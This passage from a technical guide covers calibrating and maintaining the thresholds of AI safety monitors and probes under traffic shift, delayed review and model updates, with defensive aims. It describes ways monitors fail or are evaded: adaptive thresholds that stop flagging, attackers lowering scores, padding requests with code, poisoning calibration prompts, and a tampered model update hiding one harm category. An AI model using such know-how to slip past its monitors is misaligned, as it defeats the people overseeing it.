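On three datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, WATCH raised an alert an average of 116 to 190 observations after a harmful change. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on false alerts. Unweighted martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting mainly prevents unnecessary alerts. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the underlying theorem by adding an assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data. They say the correction does not affect their experiments, none of which used text.

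A test on a language model produced a smaller gain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) used prediction-powered inference to monitor a model that answered questions, allowing a 15% chance of a false alert. The error rate passed its limit at step 280. The prediction-powered version raised an alert at about step 500, and a version that used only human labels raised one at about step 530, so the method shortened the delay by 12%. The gain would probably be smaller for rare harm, as it is when developers use the method to estimate misses.

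### Reweighting old calibration data

Once a developer knows that traffic has changed, old calibration data may still be usable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each old example the weight

w(x) = how common x is in new traffic / how common x was in the old data.

Applied to false alarms, the method chooses the lowest threshold for which

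(weight of calibration exchanges above the threshold + w_new) / (total weight + w_new) ≤ α,

where w_new is the weight of the exchange the system is about to judge. If all the weights are 1, this is the same rule that CRC Monitor uses.

Suppose 10% of 50,000 benign calibration exchanges are long prompts, but long prompts now make up half of traffic. Each long prompt gets a weight of 5 and each short one about 0.56. The uneven weights make the data less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

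(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which here is 18,000. If only 1% of the calibration exchanges were long, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 1,980. For comparison, the umbrella algorithm needs 5,990 exchanges for a limit of 0.05%.

In the 1% case, the system also can't flag long prompts, whatever they contain. A new long prompt has a weight of 50, or 0.1% of the total. That weight alone exceeds the 0.05% limit, so the threshold for long prompts is infinite. If the calibration set had no long prompts, no weighting could make it represent them.

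Developers rarely know the weights, so they have to estimate them. One way is to train a classifier to tell old exchanges from new ones and use its odds as the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA wing sections. They set prediction intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial shift, ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time, compared with 91.0% for intervals with estimated weights.

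Those measurements had five input variables, whereas text varies in many more ways. A classifier that can always recognize new exchanges, perhaps because the product now adds a standard instruction to each one, gives them infinite odds of being new. Even on the wing data, one of the two estimation methods gave a probability of 100% in about 2% of cases, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 99%. A developer will usually do better to estimate weights from a few properties that have visibly changed, such as language and length. This works if new exchanges still resemble old ones of the same language and length in other ways.

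Reweighting also assumes that the same input would still get the same label. That assumption fails after a policy change, and reweighting can't correct wrong labels.

For controlling false alarms, recalibrating the threshold on a recent sample of unlabelled traffic is often simpler than reweighting. Reweighting is more useful for data that is expensive to replace, such as expert-labelled attacks or hard negatives.

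### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to model how the data has changed. Their method was designed for prediction sets, but it translates easily to false alarms. At each benign exchange t, the system sets its threshold at the score that a share α_t of benign calibration exchanges exceed. It then updates α_t. For a false-alarm target of 0.05%, the update is

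α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(0.0005 − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the exchange was a false alarm and 0 if it was not, and γ is the step size.

A benign exchange that the system does not flag raises α_t by 0.0005γ, which lowers the threshold slightly. A false alarm reduces α_t by 0.9995γ, so it takes 0.9995/0.0005, or 1,999, unflagged benign exchanges to undo one false alarm. If false alarms occur more often than once in 2,000 benign exchanges, the threshold rises until their rate falls to that level.

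After T benign exchanges, the average false-alarm rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α_1 is the starting value. This holds for any change in traffic, including one that an adversary designs, because it follows from the update itself. In a test on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, fixed prediction intervals fell well short of their 90% target as counting moved between time zones. Adaptive intervals stayed close to it.

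However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and a useless system can meet it. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005 with a target of 10%. With the same γ and a target of 0.05%, one false alarm would cut α_t from 0.0005 to about −0.0045. The system flags nothing when α_t is zero or below, so it would be off for about the next 1,800 exchanges. Even if traffic never changed, it would be off about 60% of the time. Yet after 10 million exchanges, the formula would still guarantee an average false-alarm rate between 0.048% and 0.052%.

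### What reviewing flags can't reveal

The update depends only on which exchanges were false alarms. Only flagged exchanges can be false alarms, so reviewing the flags is enough. The system will count the harmful exchanges it misses as unflagged benign ones, but they are too rare to affect the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the example stream would produce 5,000 false alarms a day, which would take about 417 hours to review. To reduce this work, a developer could have people review a random tenth of the flags and count each false alarm they find as ten.

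Resetting the threshold to keep false alarms constant can also hide misses. Suppose the final scores of benign and harmful exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width, with the same separation as in the earlier calibration example. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, recall is 97%. If many security engineers then start using the product and benign scores rise by two standard deviations, the method raises the threshold by the same amount. False alarms stay at 5,000 a day, but recall falls to 45%. Reviewers now find 45 harmful exchanges a day instead of 97, about the same number they would find if recall had held steady and harmful exchanges had become half as common.

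If attackers instead learned to lower their scores by two standard deviations, recall would fall just as far, but the threshold would not move.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found both false alarms and missed detections in a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. Its calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Raising the threshold to the calibrated level had already cut the detections of harmful behavior by Luna from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. An adaptive method would have raised it further to reduce the false alarms, which could have eliminated the one remaining detection.

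A developer can try to control misses by also reviewing some unflagged exchanges. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) adjusts a threshold using human labels for every flagged input and a small random share of the rest. The "false positives" in its title are abnormal inputs that pass as normal, which would be misses in log screening. *ASAT* (2025) extends this approach by also updating the scoring method, but its guarantee holds only while the stream is stable, and the paper suggests starting again after a detected change. In the example stream, a random audit finds misses far too slowly to guide a threshold that changes daily.

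When a new kind of attack resembles benign traffic, moving the threshold to recover recall produces many more false alarms, so it is better to retrain the classifier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that detects unfamiliar jailbreaks and learns from them. Over successive waves of attacks, the guardrail reached its best defense rate after 2 to 38 updates (median 2).

### Delayed review and step size

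Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome arrives before the next exchange, but reviewers may take a day. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests running n copies of an algorithm in turn as a general way to handle delays of up to n rounds. Each copy then has its outcome before its next round. With a one-day delay, the example stream would need 10 million copies, each handling one exchange a day.

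Updating once a day is more practical. If f_d is the false-alarm rate that reviewers find on day d, the update becomes

α_(d+1) = α_d + Γ(0.0005 − f_d),

where Γ is γ multiplied by the number of benign exchanges in a day. Suppose a change in traffic doubles the share of benign exchanges above every threshold. The table shows the false-alarm rate on the first four days for three choices of Γ.

| Step size Γ | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
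|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.100% | 0.075% | 0.063% | 0.056% |
| 0.5 | 0.100% | 0.050% | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| 1 | 0.100% | 0% | 0.100% | 0% |

With Γ at 1, the screen alternates indefinitely between days when it raises twice the intended number of false alarms and days when it flags nothing, so its daily average is exactly the intended number.

The best step size depends on how much the traffic changes. A Γ of 0.5 is exactly right if false alarms double, but if they rise tenfold, to 0.5%, α falls so far below zero that the screen flags nothing for the next eight days. Those eight days bring the average false-alarm rate back down, but reviewers have already read 50,000 false alarms, and the system misses every harmful exchange while it flags nothing. Gibbs and Candès show that the ideal step grows with the square root of the typical shift, but a developer can't know the size of that shift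 in advance.

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that the relationship behind the long-run average still holds when feedback is delayed, but that α_t can vary over a wider range as the maximum delay grows. Reviewers may also have more pending cases than they can handle. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that can track only a limited number of pending outcomes.

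A log screen should therefore cap its threshold and alert a person when the threshold reaches the cap. The cap removes the guarantee, since false alarms may stay above the target, but an overloaded review queue is easier to notice and fix than a screen that has stopped flagging anything.

### Separate thresholds for different traffic

An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a very high rate for one group of users. Suppose 95% of benign exchanges are in English, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, and the other 5% are in a second language, with a rate of 0.62%. The overall rate is 0.05%, but benign exchanges in the second language are 31 times as likely to trigger a false alarm and account for 62% of all false alarms.

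How often a probe fires can depend on the type of text, even without any change over time. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold at which a probe for memorized text would fire at 10% of positions in a general collection. At that threshold, the probe fired at 3.8% of positions in answers with many numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. *Beyond AUROC* uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-alarm rate when benign traffic changes.

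A developer can set a separate threshold for each language, product or range of input lengths. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) set separate thresholds for different roles in language models' tool calls, then tested them through nine stages of gradual shift. With fixed thresholds, violations stayed between 0.5% and 1.0%, which was within the limit. Recalibrating during the shift kept the worst rate between 0.1% and 0.5%. Because recalibrating can make a system less useful, the paper recommends estimating how far the traffic has moved and recalibrating only when violations under the old threshold are about to exceed the limit.

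Small groups are the main difficulty. A language with 500 exchanges a day takes 12 days to supply the 5,990 that the umbrella algorithm needs for a 0.05% limit. At the same volume, the adaptive method takes four days to undo one false alarm. A developer could combine rare languages that have similar scores, or set a stricter limit for common languages and a looser one for the rest.

Groups with equal false-alarm rates can also differ in the share of harmful exchanges caught. If benign exchanges in one language score unusually high, that language needs a higher threshold, and a user with harmful intent can switch to it. Google DeepMind's MultiMax probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A higher threshold for long prompts would have prevented this, but an attacker might then have been able to hide a request by adding pages of code. Before adopting separate thresholds, the developer should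 measure recall in each group on planted cases.

### After a model update

A threshold set for one model rarely works for another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for deciding when to offer a user a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold among them. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1 by 28 points.

Setting a new threshold is not enough when the model that a probe monitors is updated. The safest procedure is to refit the probe, run the new cascade without acting on its results, recalibrate it, and only then switch to it.

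To refit a probe after a model update, the developer runs the stored training examples through the new model and retrains the probe on the new activations, using the existing labels. If there are many probes, Duan's results suggest starting with those that detect personal data. Across all the updates tested, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for these probes, compared with 36% for probes that detect harmful requests and 8% for probes that predict whether the model will refuse.

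Duan also tested a less demanding repair, realignment, which keeps the old probe and uses unlabelled text to learn how the new activations correspond to the old ones. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 damaged cases that needed it. But Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the false-alarm rate wrong at the old threshold. With one version, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases in each of three groups. With another, it was off by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases in those groups. A realigned probe therefore needs a new threshold as much as a refitted one does.

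**Running in parallel.** The new probe needs activations from the new model, so the developer has to run that model on real traffic before relying on the probe. The developer could, for example, first release the model to 1% of users, which would provide about 100,000 exchanges a day. Meanwhile, the second stage can screen all of those exchanges, adding only about 1 unit to the average compute of 6 units per exchange. The new cascade records its verdicts without affecting users, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment. Reviewers can concentrate on exchanges where the two systems disagree, since those show what the switch would change.

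Shire and Kim reset thresholds by scoring stored or fresh benign prompts with the updated model. In the nine cases of their first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. The developer should recalibrate the cascade as a whole, as in the original calibration.

An attacker who can add prompts to the calibration set can defeat this step. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is set so that ten prompts score above it. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the threshold rises above nearly all the others. After Shire and Kim inserted such prompts, the reset probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A lower target makes the attack easier. At 0.05%, an attacker could do this with 5,000 of the 10 million exchanges in a day's traffic. Having someone read the highest-scoring exchanges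 before using them for calibration is a low-effort defense.

Before switching to the new cascade, the developer should also test it on labeled harmful examples from every category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and tried to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack reduced detection in three of five runs. The drop showed up in a test on labeled prompts from all three categories, but not in the AUROC check or the estimated false-alarm rate. If the new cascade passes that test, the developer can let it act on live traffic, but should keep the old model and its cascade ready in case the first days of flags look wrong.
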